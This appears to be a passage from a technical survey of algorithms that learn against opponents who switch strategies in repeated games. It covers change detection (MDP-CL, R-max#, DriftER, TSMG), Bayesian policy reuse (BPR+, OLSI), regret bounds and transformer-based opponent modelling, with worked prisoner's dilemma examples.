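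Drift exploration raised MDP-CL's reward by 0.2 to 0.25 a round. R-max# also explores, but it did no better than MDP-CL without exploration because it spends too much of the game relearning parts of its model that are still correct. Adding model comparison to R-max# (R-max# CL) helps because the learner can then use a longer expiry time (the best value rose from 55 to 90) and still react quickly to visible switches. R-max# CL's lead over MDP-CL(DE) was statistically significant at the two higher switch rates but not at the 1 per cent rate.

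The experimenters gave every algorithm its best parameter settings for this task. Results from the bargaining task show how much these settings matter. In one version, the seller switched from a fixed to a flexible price at negotiation 100. In another, the seller switched among four strategies at random times over 500 negotiations. The table gives the average reward of R-max# for different expiry times.

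| Expiry time τ | One switch, at negotiation 100 | Switches at random times |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
| 120 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| 140 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| R-max, knowledge never expires | 1.79 | 1.68 |

When the seller switches strategy once, τ works best near 100, the actual time of the switch. At that setting, the learner finishes its initial exploration by about negotiation 25 and begins to explore again around 105, just after the seller changes. With τ = 60, it explores from 65 to 95, finds nothing new, and has to explore again from 125. With τ = 140, it keeps paying the old price for 45 negotiations. At either of these settings, it earns less than plain R-max, which never detects the switch.

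When the switches came at random, no expiry time stood out. Every setting beat R-max, but the best setting's margin was only about 60 per cent of its margin in the other game. R-max# can therefore help a lot if you know when the opponent tends to switch, but you can expect only a modest improvement otherwise.

Relearning can lower payoffs when a switch doesn't change the best response. In another test, the opponent mixed Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov and swapped their weights halfway through 500 rounds. Cooperation was the best response before and after the swap. R-max, which kept its old model, earned 2.86 to 2.91 per round, while R-max# with τ = 250 earned 2.63 to 2.75.

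### Counting wrong predictions

DriftER checks for a switch in every round instead of comparing whole models. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* (2015), partly because MDP-CL's window and threshold depend heavily on the game and the opponent. The learner first builds a model and calculates a best response. It then uses the model to predict the next state and records whether each prediction was right. After each round, it calculates the error rate so far and a 95 per cent confidence interval around it. If the upper limit of the interval rises in n successive rounds, the learner restarts.

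The rule is simpler than it looks. After 2 wrong predictions in 20, the upper limit is 0.30. Another wrong prediction raises it to 0.35, and another right one lowers it to 0.29. This pattern is general: once the record contains at least one right prediction, every wrong one raises the limit and every right one lowers it. So n successive rises are just n wrong predictions in a row, and the confidence interval has no influence on when the learner restarts. (The 2015 version asked only for m rises in the last n rounds, which allows for an occasional right prediction.)

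*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) gives a theorem on how large n should be. If the upper limit has risen n times in a row, with n of order log δ / log ε, DriftER detects the switch with probability 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the opponent does not switch while the learner is building its model, and that the opponent makes a mistake or experiments with probability at most ε in any round.

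With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 4.61/1.61 = 2.9, so n = 3. An opponent who has not switched produces three surprises in a row with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, which is below 1 per cent. This calculation bounds the chance that a particular run of three surprises is a false alarm. The theorem assumes that the rises have already happened, so it does not limit how often a real switch fails to produce them. If the opponent goes from Bully to Tit-for-Tat while the learner keeps defecting, every prediction stays right and no value of n will detect the switch. DriftER relies on drift exploration for such cases, and the theorem does not bound how long that takes.

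Even as a bound on false alarms, it covers only one of the many moments in a game. The table assumes that 20 per cent of predictions are wrong when nothing has changed, as they would be against an opponent who plays rock with probability 0.8 and paper with probability 0.2. The last two columns give the average delay in detecting a switch that makes 80 per cent of predictions wrong (the opponent swaps the two probabilities) and one that makes half of them wrong.

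| Wrong predictions in a row, n | Average rounds between false alarms | Delay, 80% wrong | Delay, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 155 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 10.3 | 62 |
| 7 | 97,655 | 18.8 | 254 |

With n = 3, a learner would restart about six times in 1,000 rounds against an opponent who never switches. Reducing the risk of any false alarm in such a game to 1 per cent requires n = 7, but the learner then takes about 250 rounds to notice a moderate change of strategy. Requiring an unbroken run also wastes evidence, because a single correct prediction resets the count. The up-and-down counter described earlier, with its limit at 6, detects the swap of probabilities slightly faster than a run of five and raises false alarms less than half as often.

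DriftER nonetheless detected the switch sooner than MDP-CL in its original test, a simulated wholesale energy market in which brokers bid for electricity. The rival broker bid up to 20 for the first 100 time slots and up to 34 for the remaining 150. Over ten runs, DriftER took 33 slots on average to detect the change, while MDP-CL, with a window of 25, took 85. DriftER also traded about 50% more energy, but its average profit was no higher (253 against 261 for MDP-CL), and profits varied widely between runs. When the rival's bids were noisy, the two learners again earned about the same, though DriftER's rival made 229 and MDP-CL's rival made 306.

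### A test between epochs

None of these algorithms comes with a bound on tracking regret. *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) gives one for an algorithm called TSMG. TSMG applies to Markov games, in which the payoff table can change from round to round depending on a state that both players influence. A repeated game with the last few moves as its state is a special case.

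TSMG uses Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. The learner assumes that the opponent's strategy belongs to a family described by a few parameters, for example the weights on four basic strategies, and starts with a belief over the possible values, called the prior. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every move. Play proceeds in epochs of at least L rounds, and at the start of each one the learner does the following:

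1. For each state, compare how often the opponent chose each move in the last epoch and in the one before it. Add up the absolute differences for that state, and take the largest total over all states.
2. If this number exceeds a threshold b, reset the belief to the prior.
3. Draw one set of parameters at random from the belief and play the best response to it until the epoch ends.

The random draw makes the learner explore. While the belief is spread out, the draws differ and the learner tries different responses. As the belief narrows, the learner settles on one.

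Without the reset, the method can fail badly, as DiGiovanni and Tewari show with a small game called Bach-or-Stravinsky. Two players want to choose the same concert. The learner earns 1 if both choose the first, 0.5 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The opponent always picks the second concert in odd phases and the first in even ones, and all phases are equally long. The learner eventually estimates that the opponent picks each concert about half the time, so it always picks the first. It then loses 0.5 a round in every odd phase, and its regret grows like T/4.

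With the reset, the expected regret in the worst case is

$$O\left(\ell + \sqrt{\ell T \log(T \log T)}\right)$$

which matches the floor of √(ℓT) except for the logarithm and the small extra term ℓ. The proof treats the game as a chain of shorter ones. Suppose the test raises no false alarm during a phase and detects the switch at its end within two epochs. Then the learner's regret during the phase is that of posterior sampling against a fixed opponent, about √n for a phase of n rounds, plus the cost of at most two epochs of outdated play. After the reset the learner is back at its prior and faces a fresh game with one phase fewer. Over ℓ phases the square roots add up to at most √(ℓT), and the delays add the term ℓ.

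Detection may take two epochs. If the opponent switches near the end of an epoch, the data from that epoch look almost the same as the data before it, and the test misses the switch. The following epoch lies entirely in the new phase, so the test can detect the difference there. A threshold in the right range keeps the probability of each kind of failure below 1/√(ℓT) per phase. A failure can lose at most T points, so the expected loss from failures over all phases is again of order √(ℓT).

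The bound does not contain N, which is infinite because the family of strategies is continuous. Instead, it requires the prior to give enough probability to strategies close to each one the opponent will use. The test works on raw frequencies and can react to any new strategy, but after the reset TSMG can only learn strategies within its family. The four methods thus differ in how fully they avoid needing a list of strategies, and TSMG gives up part of that freedom to get its guarantee. MASTER does not model the opponent and reaches the same rate in ℓ and T. Its original paper contained no experiments, and *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) set out to provide them.

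### TSMG in simulation

DiGiovanni and Tewari ran games of 100,000 rounds with six phases and epochs of 2,500 rounds. They drew ten random schedules of switches, played 30 games on each, and reported the average regret on the worst schedule. They compared TSMG with posterior sampling without resets, posterior sampling with resets at fixed times, and a variant of TSMG that compares the learner's estimated parameters between epochs instead of move frequencies. TSMG's regret grew roughly like √T in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game where two players cross a grid without colliding. In the grid game, its regret was less than half that of the two methods without detection.

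In Bach-or-Stravinsky, TSMG's regret was lower than without detection but still looked close to linear, probably because the test could not reliably detect most of the opponent's switches. In each phase the opponent put a weight of 0.85 on one of four basic strategies and 0.05 on each of the others. For the prisoner's dilemma, the distance that the test measures is 1.6 at every switch, just above the threshold of 1.5. For Bach-or-Stravinsky, the true distances at the five switches are 0.27, 1.07, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.27. Only one exceeds the threshold, and the test could catch the others only through chance fluctuations in states that seldom occur. The variant that compares parameters did better here, as one would expect, because the weights change by the same large amount at every switch.

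DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that their threshold of 1.5 did not come from the theorem. For the prisoner's dilemma experiment, which had 16 states, two moves and 2,500-round epochs, their formula requires a threshold of at least 4.9, but two sets of frequencies can never differ by more than 2. Even under the most favourable assumptions, no threshold would satisfy the formula unless the epochs were longer than the whole game. The theorem shows how regret grows in very long games, and the experiments show that a hand-picked threshold can work in much shorter ones, but neither result directly supports the other.

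### Tuning, long phases and forgetting

One objection to detection is the tuning it requires. MDP-CL needs w and κ, R-max# needs τ, DriftER needs n and a length for its learning period, and TSMG needs L and b. The right values depend on how often the opponent switches and how much its strategies differ, which the learner doesn't know. Rough values often work, though. When switches came at random, R-max# beat R-max at every expiry time tested, and R-max# CL did so by a wider margin on average. But in the Bach-or-Stravinsky results, a threshold that suited one game could barely detect switches in another.

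The requirement that phases be long is harder to relax. An opponent that switches with probability 1 per cent each round has a 26 per cent chance of switching during 30 rounds of learning, in which case the learner's model mixes two strategies. TSMG assumes that each phase lasts at least two epochs, which meant 5,000 rounds in the experiments. DiGiovanni and Tewari defend this assumption by arguing that a sophisticated opponent has no reason to switch faster than the learner can follow, because it changes strategy only after the learner has refused to go along with the current one. Their argument is plausible if the opponent wants to teach the learner something, but much less so if it wants to confuse the learner, as a poker player might.

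A learner that doesn't start with a list of possible opponent strategies still has to decide how many past rounds the opponent's strategy can depend on. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested R-max# against an opponent who retaliates only after three defections in a row and later switches to Tit-for-Tat. R-max# earned 2.73 when it remembered one round and 2.83 when it remembered two. When the opponent needed only two defections to retaliate, R-max# earned 2.86 with one round and 2.58 with two, because one round was enough and remembering two gave it 32 state-action pairs to learn instead of 8.

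Restarting may also be harmful, because random play shows the opponent that the learner no longer knows how to respond. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) considers an opponent that learns, where each trial of a strategy also reveals it and earlier wins can overstate how well it will do next time. This problem differs from that of facing an opponent who switches between fixed strategies, but it affects any method that has to experiment again after every switch.

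The most serious objection is that the learner forgets everything after each switch. Suppose an opponent alternates between Tit-for-Tat and Bully through 100 phases of 100 rounds. A learner that plays randomly for 30 rounds after each switch loses about 30 points each time it relearns Tit-for-Tat and 15 each time it relearns Bully. These losses total about 2,250 points, not counting those from the delay in detecting switches. If it learned each strategy only once, it would lose about 45. The √(ℓT) bound for TSMG has the same weakness, since it treats every phase as a new problem even if the opponent has only two strategies.

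A learner can detect a switch without discarding its old model. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues ended their paper on energy markets by proposing to keep that model and use it to speed up learning. A learner that stores its models can check after each switch whether one of them fits before it starts to explore, as BPR+ does. This way, it builds its own list of candidate models as it plays.

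## Keeping a belief over a list of known strategies

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) presents BPR+, a learning algorithm for playing against opponents who return to their old strategies. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, BPR+ played against the Bully strategy twice. It took about 60 rounds to learn how to respond the first time, when it had no model of Bully, and about 3 rounds the second time. This difference is the strongest argument for keeping a list of known strategies.

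A learner with a list of known strategies only has to find out which one fits the opponent's moves. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that each candidate specifies a complete behaviour, so the learner can plan for situations it has never met. For example, once it has recognised Tit-for-Tat, it knows that the opponent will retaliate against defection, without having to defect to find out.

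### Updating the belief when the opponent may switch

Write β_t(i) for the probability that the learner gives to candidate i, out of N, after round t, p(i) for its probability at the start, and η for the chance that the opponent draws a new strategy in any given round. Each round has two steps:

$$\tilde\beta_t(i) = (1-\eta)\,\beta_{t-1}(i) + \eta\, p(i)$$

$$\beta_t(i) = \frac{P_i(b_t)\,\tilde\beta_t(i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j(b_t)\,\tilde\beta_t(j)}$$

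The first line accounts for a possible switch. With probability 1 − η the opponent has kept its strategy and the old belief still holds. Otherwise the opponent has redrawn its strategy from p, and the learner knows only what it knew at the start. The second line is Bayes' rule, where P_i(b_t) is the probability that candidate i plays the opponent's observed move b_t. The two steps are exact for an opponent who redraws its strategy from p at a constant rate, like the one in the 1,000-round games described earlier.

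Suppose the list contains Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully, each with a starting probability of one third, and η is 0.01. Each strategy makes its prescribed move 90 per cent of the time and the other move by mistake. The learner plays the best response to the most likely strategy and favours Tit-for-Tat in a tie. The opponent plays Tit-for-Tat for 20 rounds and then switches to Bully. The last three columns give the learner's belief after seeing the opponent's move.

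| Round | Outcome of the round before | Learner plays | Opponent plays | Tit-for-Tat | Pavlov | Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both defected | C | D | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 2 | Only the opponent defected | C | C | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Both cooperated | C | C | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20 | Both cooperated | C | C | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 21 | Both cooperated | C | D | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
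| 22 | Only the opponent defected | C | D | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 23 | Only the opponent defected | C | D | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 24 | Only the opponent defected | D | D | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 25 | Both defected | C | D | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 26 | Only the opponent defected | D | D | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Two rounds at the start are enough to identify the opponent's strategy. After mutual defection only Pavlov would cooperate, and after a round in which only the opponent defected only Tit-for-Tat would. During the long spell of cooperation, the probability of Pavlov rises from 0.02 to 0.07, because a switch from Tit-for-Tat to Pavlov would not change the opponent's moves and is more likely to have happened as more rounds pass.

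After the real switch, three defections nearly eliminate Tit-for-Tat, but they fit Pavlov as well as Bully because the two players' moves differ each time. The learner defects in round 24, which makes the moves match, and the opponent's reply in round 25 points to Bully. The learner loses 4 points because of the switch, earning 0 instead of 1 in four rounds. It would lose 15 points by playing randomly against Bully for thirty rounds.

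Without the switch step, old evidence outweighs new evidence, as it does in fictitious play. If Tit-for-Tat and Bully are the only candidates, each round of mutual cooperation divides the odds on Bully by nine, and each unexpected defection multiplies them by nine. After 100 rounds of cooperation, the learner needs about 100 defections before it favors Bully. If the candidates never make mistakes, the learner cannot recover, because a single contradictory move sets a candidate's probability to zero permanently. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an opponent who chooses at random each round between a strategy that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once both moves have appeared, both candidates have probability zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

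The switch step prevents this by keeping every candidate's probability above η/N before each observation. The value of η matters little when the candidates make clearly different predictions. Here, making η ten times smaller would delay recognition by only about one round, because one surprising move shifts the odds by a factor of nine.

BPR+ simply adds a small number γ to every probability after each update. Rescaling the results so that they sum to 1 gives exactly the switch step above, with equal starting probabilities and η = Nγ/(1 + Nγ). Choosing γ therefore sets the assumed switch rate. With three candidates, for example, γ = 0.0034 corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of a switch per round.

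### Bayesian policy reuse

BPR+ extends *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015), a method for problems without an opponent. An agent faces an unfamiliar task with only a few attempts and a library of policies, or strategies, that it learned on earlier tasks. Before the new task begins, the agent tries every policy on every known type of task and records how much each policy earns and what signals it produces. A signal can be anything related to performance, from the full record of moves to the total payoff of an attempt. In the new task, the agent picks a policy, plays it for a whole attempt, and uses the signal to update its belief about which known type the task resembles.

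Their first illustration is a robot golfer with four clubs, three shots and no way to measure the distance to the hole. It has practised on holes of 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards, and now faces one of 179. It uses a 6-iron, which has a range of about 150 yards, and the ball lands well short. That result best fits the 170-yard hole, where the robot would use its 3-iron, which has a range of about 180 yards. One shot with the wrong club is therefore enough to identify the right one. A learner that treated the clubs as unrelated options would have to try all four, but it has only three shots.

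Rosman and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the next policy. The agent can play the policy with the highest expected payoff most of the time and a random one occasionally. It can sample a type from its belief and play the best policy for that type, as TSMG does with opponents. Or it can score each policy on its payoff and the information it would provide. One of these scores, the knowledge gradient, multiplies the expected benefit of the information by the number of attempts left, so the agent experiments early but not near the end.

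They measure success by regret against the best policy in the library, which may be far from the best possible policy. The method also assumes that the task stays the same throughout and that no task outside the known types needs a new policy. Opponents who switch strategies violate the first assumption, and opponents with new strategies may violate the second.

### How BPR+ adds new strategies to its list

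In BPR+, the tasks are opponent strategies and the policies are the best responses to them. The signal is the payoff of each round. In the prisoner's dilemma this is as informative as the opponent's move, because the learner knows its own move and the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 4 are all different. The algorithm adds the following to Bayesian policy reuse:

1. After each update it applies the floor γ, so that no candidate disappears for good.
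2. It continues drift exploration, more often when recent payoffs have been low and less often when they have been high.
3. It calculates how probable the recent payoffs are under each known strategy, given the policy in use, and averages this over n rounds. If the average stays below a threshold ρ for every candidate for n rounds, BPR+ concludes that the strategy is new.
4. It then learns the new strategy and its best response from a fixed number of exploratory rounds, as MDP-CL does.
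5. It adds the new strategy and response to its records, and estimates how each old response would do against the new strategy and how the new response would do against each old strategy.

The last step runs in simulation on stored models and uses no rounds of play. With two known strategies, adding a third requires five new performance estimates: two for the old responses against the new strategy, two for the new response against the old strategies, and one for the new response against the new strategy.

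The test in step 3 uses payoffs under current play, so shadowing affects it too. Suppose the list contains Tit-for-Tat and the opponent adopts a new strategy, unconditional cooperation. A learner who cooperates still gets 3 in every round, as it would against Tit-for-Tat, so it has no sign of a switch. The best response is now to defect for 4 a round, but the learner can discover this only through drift exploration. The learning phase has the same weakness as in the detection methods, since Hernandez-Leal and colleagues assume that the opponent does not switch during it.

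### What BPR+ earned

The main comparison was with a priori MDP-CL, a version of MDP-CL that also starts with a list of the opponent's possible strategies. It plays random moves until the observed play matches one of the stored models perfectly. Because both learners have the same knowledge, the comparison shows how much keeping a belief helps in using it.

Against a fixed opponent, BPR+ reached the best possible payoff in fewer than 5 rounds for all three strategies. A priori MDP-CL needed about 15 rounds against Bully and more than 20 against Pavlov. BPR+ sometimes mistook a Pavlov player for Tit-for-Tat, but this did not lower its payoff. When the opponent switched from Tit-for-Tat to Bully halfway through 100 rounds, BPR+ detected the change within 3 rounds, while a priori MDP-CL took more than 30.

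The table gives the average payoff per round for each of the six possible switches, over 100 games of 100 rounds with the switch halfway through each game.

| Opponent switches | Perfect play | BPR+ | BPR+ without drift exploration | A priori MDP-CL | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to Tit-for-Tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Bully to Pavlov | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
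| Pavlov to Tit-for-Tat | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.09 |
| Pavlov to Bully | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Bully | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Pavlov | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.08 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Drift exploration lowered the payoff slightly in four of the six cases, by 0.16 in total, and raised it by 0.68 when the opponent switched from Bully to Tit-for-Tat. Without drift exploration, BPR+ kept defecting to the end in that case and earned about 1 point a round. Even with it, this switch was the hardest. BPR+ fell short by 0.33 points a round, or 33 over the game, which equals about 16 rounds of missed cooperation.

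BPR+ had a smaller lead over a priori MDP-CL in games with longer phases. In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues (2016) tested an opponent who chose a strategy at random every 200 rounds. When the learners knew the three strategies in advance, BPR+ averaged 2.24, a priori MDP-CL 2.18 and WoLF-PHC 1.71, against 2.53 for perfect play. When they started with no information, the averages were 2.17, 2.11 and 1.77, against 2.32 for perfect play. BPR+ led a priori MDP-CL by 0.06 both times, compared with 0.23 in the games with 50-round phases, because a learner has more time to make up for a slow start in a 200-round phase.

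All these games involve three strategies that behave very differently, so the results show that recognition can be fast but give little idea of how the method would cope with dozens of similar candidates. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues chose ρ = 0.8 and n = 7 by experiment and left guarantees on detecting switches to future work.

### Opponents drawn one after another

A player on an online gaming site meets a series of strangers, each for a few short games, and may not know when one replaces another. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, in *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, designed OLSI (Opponent Learning in Sequential Interactions) for this setting. Each game is a Markov game of several moves. OLSI updates its belief by Bayes' rule after every move. It applies the switch step only between games, and the weight in that step depends on how many games have passed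 since the last switch. (The paper describes this weight as the probability of a switch, but its formula applies it to the old belief, so it has to be the probability that the opponent has stayed the same.)

The candidates need not be specific strategies. In the experiment, they were a friend who plays to maximise the learner's payoff, a foe who plays to minimise it, and a model that OLSI built from the observed frequencies of the opponent's moves. The learner moved across a small grid towards one of two goals, worth 5 and 10. A friendly opponent let it reach the better goal, and a hostile one blocked the way.

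The opponent changed every 10 games. For the first 100 games or so, OLSI was still learning the grid and sometimes did badly. After that, it got 10 with friends and 5 with foes. Pepper, which OLSI extends, uses a single model for all opponents and mostly chose the safe 5, even with friends. By the end of the 500 games, OLSI's total was growing as fast as that of a player who always knew the best response.

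The switching model made this test easier than most real situations. In the experiment that tracked the belief, the model's mean switch time was 10 games, with a standard deviation of 1, and the opponent switched after exactly 10. The belief began to weaken in game 9, before the switch. R-max# also did best when its expiry time matched the true time of the switch. Testing OLSI against opponents that switch after 3 or 30 games would show how much it depends on knowing the schedule.

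### The exact solution and why it is hard to compute

The update rule gives the learner a belief but doesn't determine how to act on it. Playing the best response to the most likely strategy ignores that some moves reveal more than others about which strategy the opponent is using. The hidden-mode Markov decision process, which Choi, Yeung and Zhang introduced in 1999, defines an exact solution that takes this into account. In this model, the environment has a small number of modes, each with its own fixed rules. One mode is active at a time, it can change from round to round, and the learner never observes it directly. With a switching opponent, the modes are the opponent's strategies.

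In the prisoner's dilemma with three candidate strategies, the full state consists of the outcome of the last round (four possibilities) and the opponent's strategy (three), which makes 12 states. The learner sees only the outcome. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best move depends on the learner's belief about the opponent's strategy as well as on the last outcome.

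Solving this process would make a separate rule for drift exploration unnecessary, because the solution already accounts for the value of information. Suppose the learner has identified Bully and both players keep defecting. The switch step slowly raises the probability of Tit-for-Tat even though play stays the same. If each of the three strategies is equally likely at every redraw, Bully switches to Tit-for-Tat with probability η/3 per round. The earlier formula then gives a best interval of about 17 rounds between probes, by which time the probability of Tit-for-Tat has risen to about 5 per cent. An exact solution would find this threshold for probing without the formula and adjust it to the number of rounds left.

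Planning is difficult because the belief can take infinitely many values. The learner could plan over histories instead, but the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes per round, which gives more than a million histories of 10 rounds and more than a trillion of 20. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows an efficient method for any of these problems.

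The computation is manageable when there are few candidate strategies. With three, a grid of beliefs in steps of 1 per cent has 5,151 points, and a computer can work through all of them. With ten, the grid has about 4 trillion points. The formulation also needs the complete list of strategies in advance and cannot learn a new one during play.

Albrecht and colleagues use a general algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), that plans in a similar way. For each possible move, it considers the ways play could continue, weights them by its current belief, and accounts for how that belief would change. Planning this way leads it to explore automatically, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds it looks ahead. In practice the user has to limit the planning depth, and a learner that looks only a few rounds ahead may again miss the value of a probe.

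### When beliefs come right

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved the central result on this kind of learning in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. If a player's initial belief gives some probability to every event that can actually happen, updating by Bayes' rule leads in the long run to accurate predictions of future play. This condition holds if the opponent's true strategy is on the list with a positive probability, however small. If all players learn this way and respond optimally to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

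The theorem covers only predictions, and a learner needs more than that to exploit an opponent. Under shadowing, a learner can predict every move correctly forever and still keep playing the wrong response. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which even a deliberate test doesn't reveal which strategy the opponent uses. The opponent copies cooperation, but after a defection it starts to defect forever with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its strategy. The learner can trigger this permanent defection only once, and it could happen under either strategy.

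For a switching opponent, the condition on the initial belief is the harder part to satisfy. Kalai and Lehrer's strategies may depend on the round number, so "Tit-for-Tat for 100 rounds, then Bully" counts as one strategy, and a learner with this plan on its list would predict the switch. But the number of possible plans is enormous, and the usual shortcut, which assumes a constant switch rate η, violates the condition because it gives zero probability to the opponent never switching again. In the worked example, the learner always gives Bully a probability of at least 0.3 per cent, so it never stops expecting slightly too many defections from a Tit-for-Tat player.

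The error is tiny and worth accepting. A learner could avoid it by assuming that switches become rarer over time, quickly enough that the expected total is finite. Its predictions would then become exact against any opponent who eventually settles on one strategy from the list, but it would react more and more slowly to new switches, as AWESOME does.

Albrecht and colleagues extended Kalai and Lehrer's result to games with changing states, for an opponent whose strategy stays fixed. For opponents who redraw their strategy every round, they propose adding the probabilities that each candidate strategy gave to the observed moves instead of multiplying them. One unexpected move then cannot eliminate a candidate, and the belief can converge to the proportions in which the opponent uses its strategies. The proof requires that the candidates almost never predict the same move and almost never randomise.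 Without these conditions, the belief can converge to the wrong proportions. For example, if one candidate always plays A, the other plays A half the time, and the opponent always uses the first, the belief settles at two thirds on the first and one third on the second.

Knowing the correct proportions helps little against an opponent who keeps each strategy for a long time, as in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game. The learner needs to know the current strategy, and the ordinary product with a switch step works better for this.

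Albrecht and colleagues ran HBA on 78 two-player games with two moves per player, and gave it ten candidate strategies that always included the opponent's true one. HBA often identified the opponent in 3 to 5 rounds and usually in fewer than 20. Even so, the starting probabilities significantly affected long-run payoffs, because they changed HBA's opening moves and the opponents adapted to those.

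When both sides learn, the condition in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem can be impossible to meet. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) proves that in some very simple games, players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other even approximately. This matters less when the opponent follows a few fixed rules, but it shows that Bayes' rule alone cannot handle every intelligent opponent.

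### A regret bound with a hidden state

None of these results limits what a learner loses while its belief is still wrong. Li and Stoltz (2026), in *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, prove such a limit for a related problem, in which a hidden state changes at random in each round according to fixed probabilities. The learner sees information, called the context, whose distribution depends on the state, then chooses an option and receives a payoff that depends on the state, the context and the option. It knows how many states there are but has to learn everything else, including how often they change.

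The regret is at most on the order of T^(7/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simpler model, where payoffs depend on the belief about the state rather than the state itself, the bound is T^(3/4). It would be √T if the learner in that simpler model could calculate the correct belief from the start, so the difference comes from having to learn how the hidden state behaves. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these rates are about 178,000, 32,000 and 1,000. Li and Stoltz do not prove that T^(7/8) is the best possible and suggest that a better analysis might lower it.

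The bound holds even if the state changes in a fixed share of all rounds, where the √(ℓT) bounds for tracking regret become useless because ℓ grows in proportion to T. Li and Stoltz achieve this by using a weaker benchmark, an ideal player who knows all the probabilities but, like the learner, has to infer the current state from the contexts. Against an opponent who switches every few rounds, this is a more sensible comparison than tracking regret, whose ideal player always knows the current strategy.

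Li and Stoltz also assume that the hidden state's past influence fades quickly and that the learner's choices don't affect how contexts arrive. Choosing the wrong option therefore can't stop the learner from tracking the state, so shadowing doesn't arise. A version for conditional opponents would have to account for shadowing.

### Neural networks in place of tables

Tables of states and rewards become unmanageable in games with images or long sequences of moves. Deep BPR+, published in 2018, replaced the tables in BPR+ with neural networks. It identified the opponent's strategy from its moves as well as the payoffs, and combined its stored responses into one network so that it could learn new ones faster. Bayes-ToMoP, from about the same time, extended the approach to opponents that reason about the learner's strategy. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022)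 kept the belief over known tasks and focused on the model that links each task to its signals, the part that grows fastest with the size of the problem.

Later work often dropped the explicit list of strategies. TAO (Transformer Against Opponent, 2024) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on recorded games against many opponents. In a new game, the network uses the opponent's recent moves to adapt its play without further training. The candidate strategies are implicit in the training data, and the belief over them is also implicit.

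*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) applies a transformer to Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. The network first learns to predict the opponent's moves while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then gradually learns to play the best response, and training pushes it further from equilibrium against weaker opponents. The 50 training opponents were distorted versions of the equilibrium strategy, such as players who call or raise too often. The 12 test opponents were new but were generated by the same procedure.

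Against the same opponents, StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes in poker) more per hand than the equilibrium strategy. A perfect best response would have gained about 0.46, so StratFormer captured roughly a quarter of the possible gain. It did best against the wildest player, earning 0.84 out of a possible 1.26. Against a player who called moderately too often, it did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy, apparently because it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. It also did 0.05 worse against the equilibrium strategy itself.

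These opponents never switch, and Caen and colleagues leave those who change during a match to future work. StratFormer's input includes how often the opponent has folded, called and raised since the first hand. After a switch, these frequencies would adjust as slowly as the counts in fictitious play. The network also receives the individual moves and could learn to give more weight to recent ones, but only if it trained against opponents who switch.

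Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, returns to an explicit list and to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Kang argues that agents built on language models do not maximise expected payoff exactly but behave more like posterior samplers, as TSMG does. The first step of the proof is to limit the loss from responding to a single draw from the belief. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is at most

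$$D = 1 - \sum_{i} \beta(i)^2$$

which is the probability that two independent draws from the belief would differ. For the belief in round 20 of the worked example, D is about 0.13. As the belief concentrates on one candidate, D falls to zero. Kang proves that when all players behave like this, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

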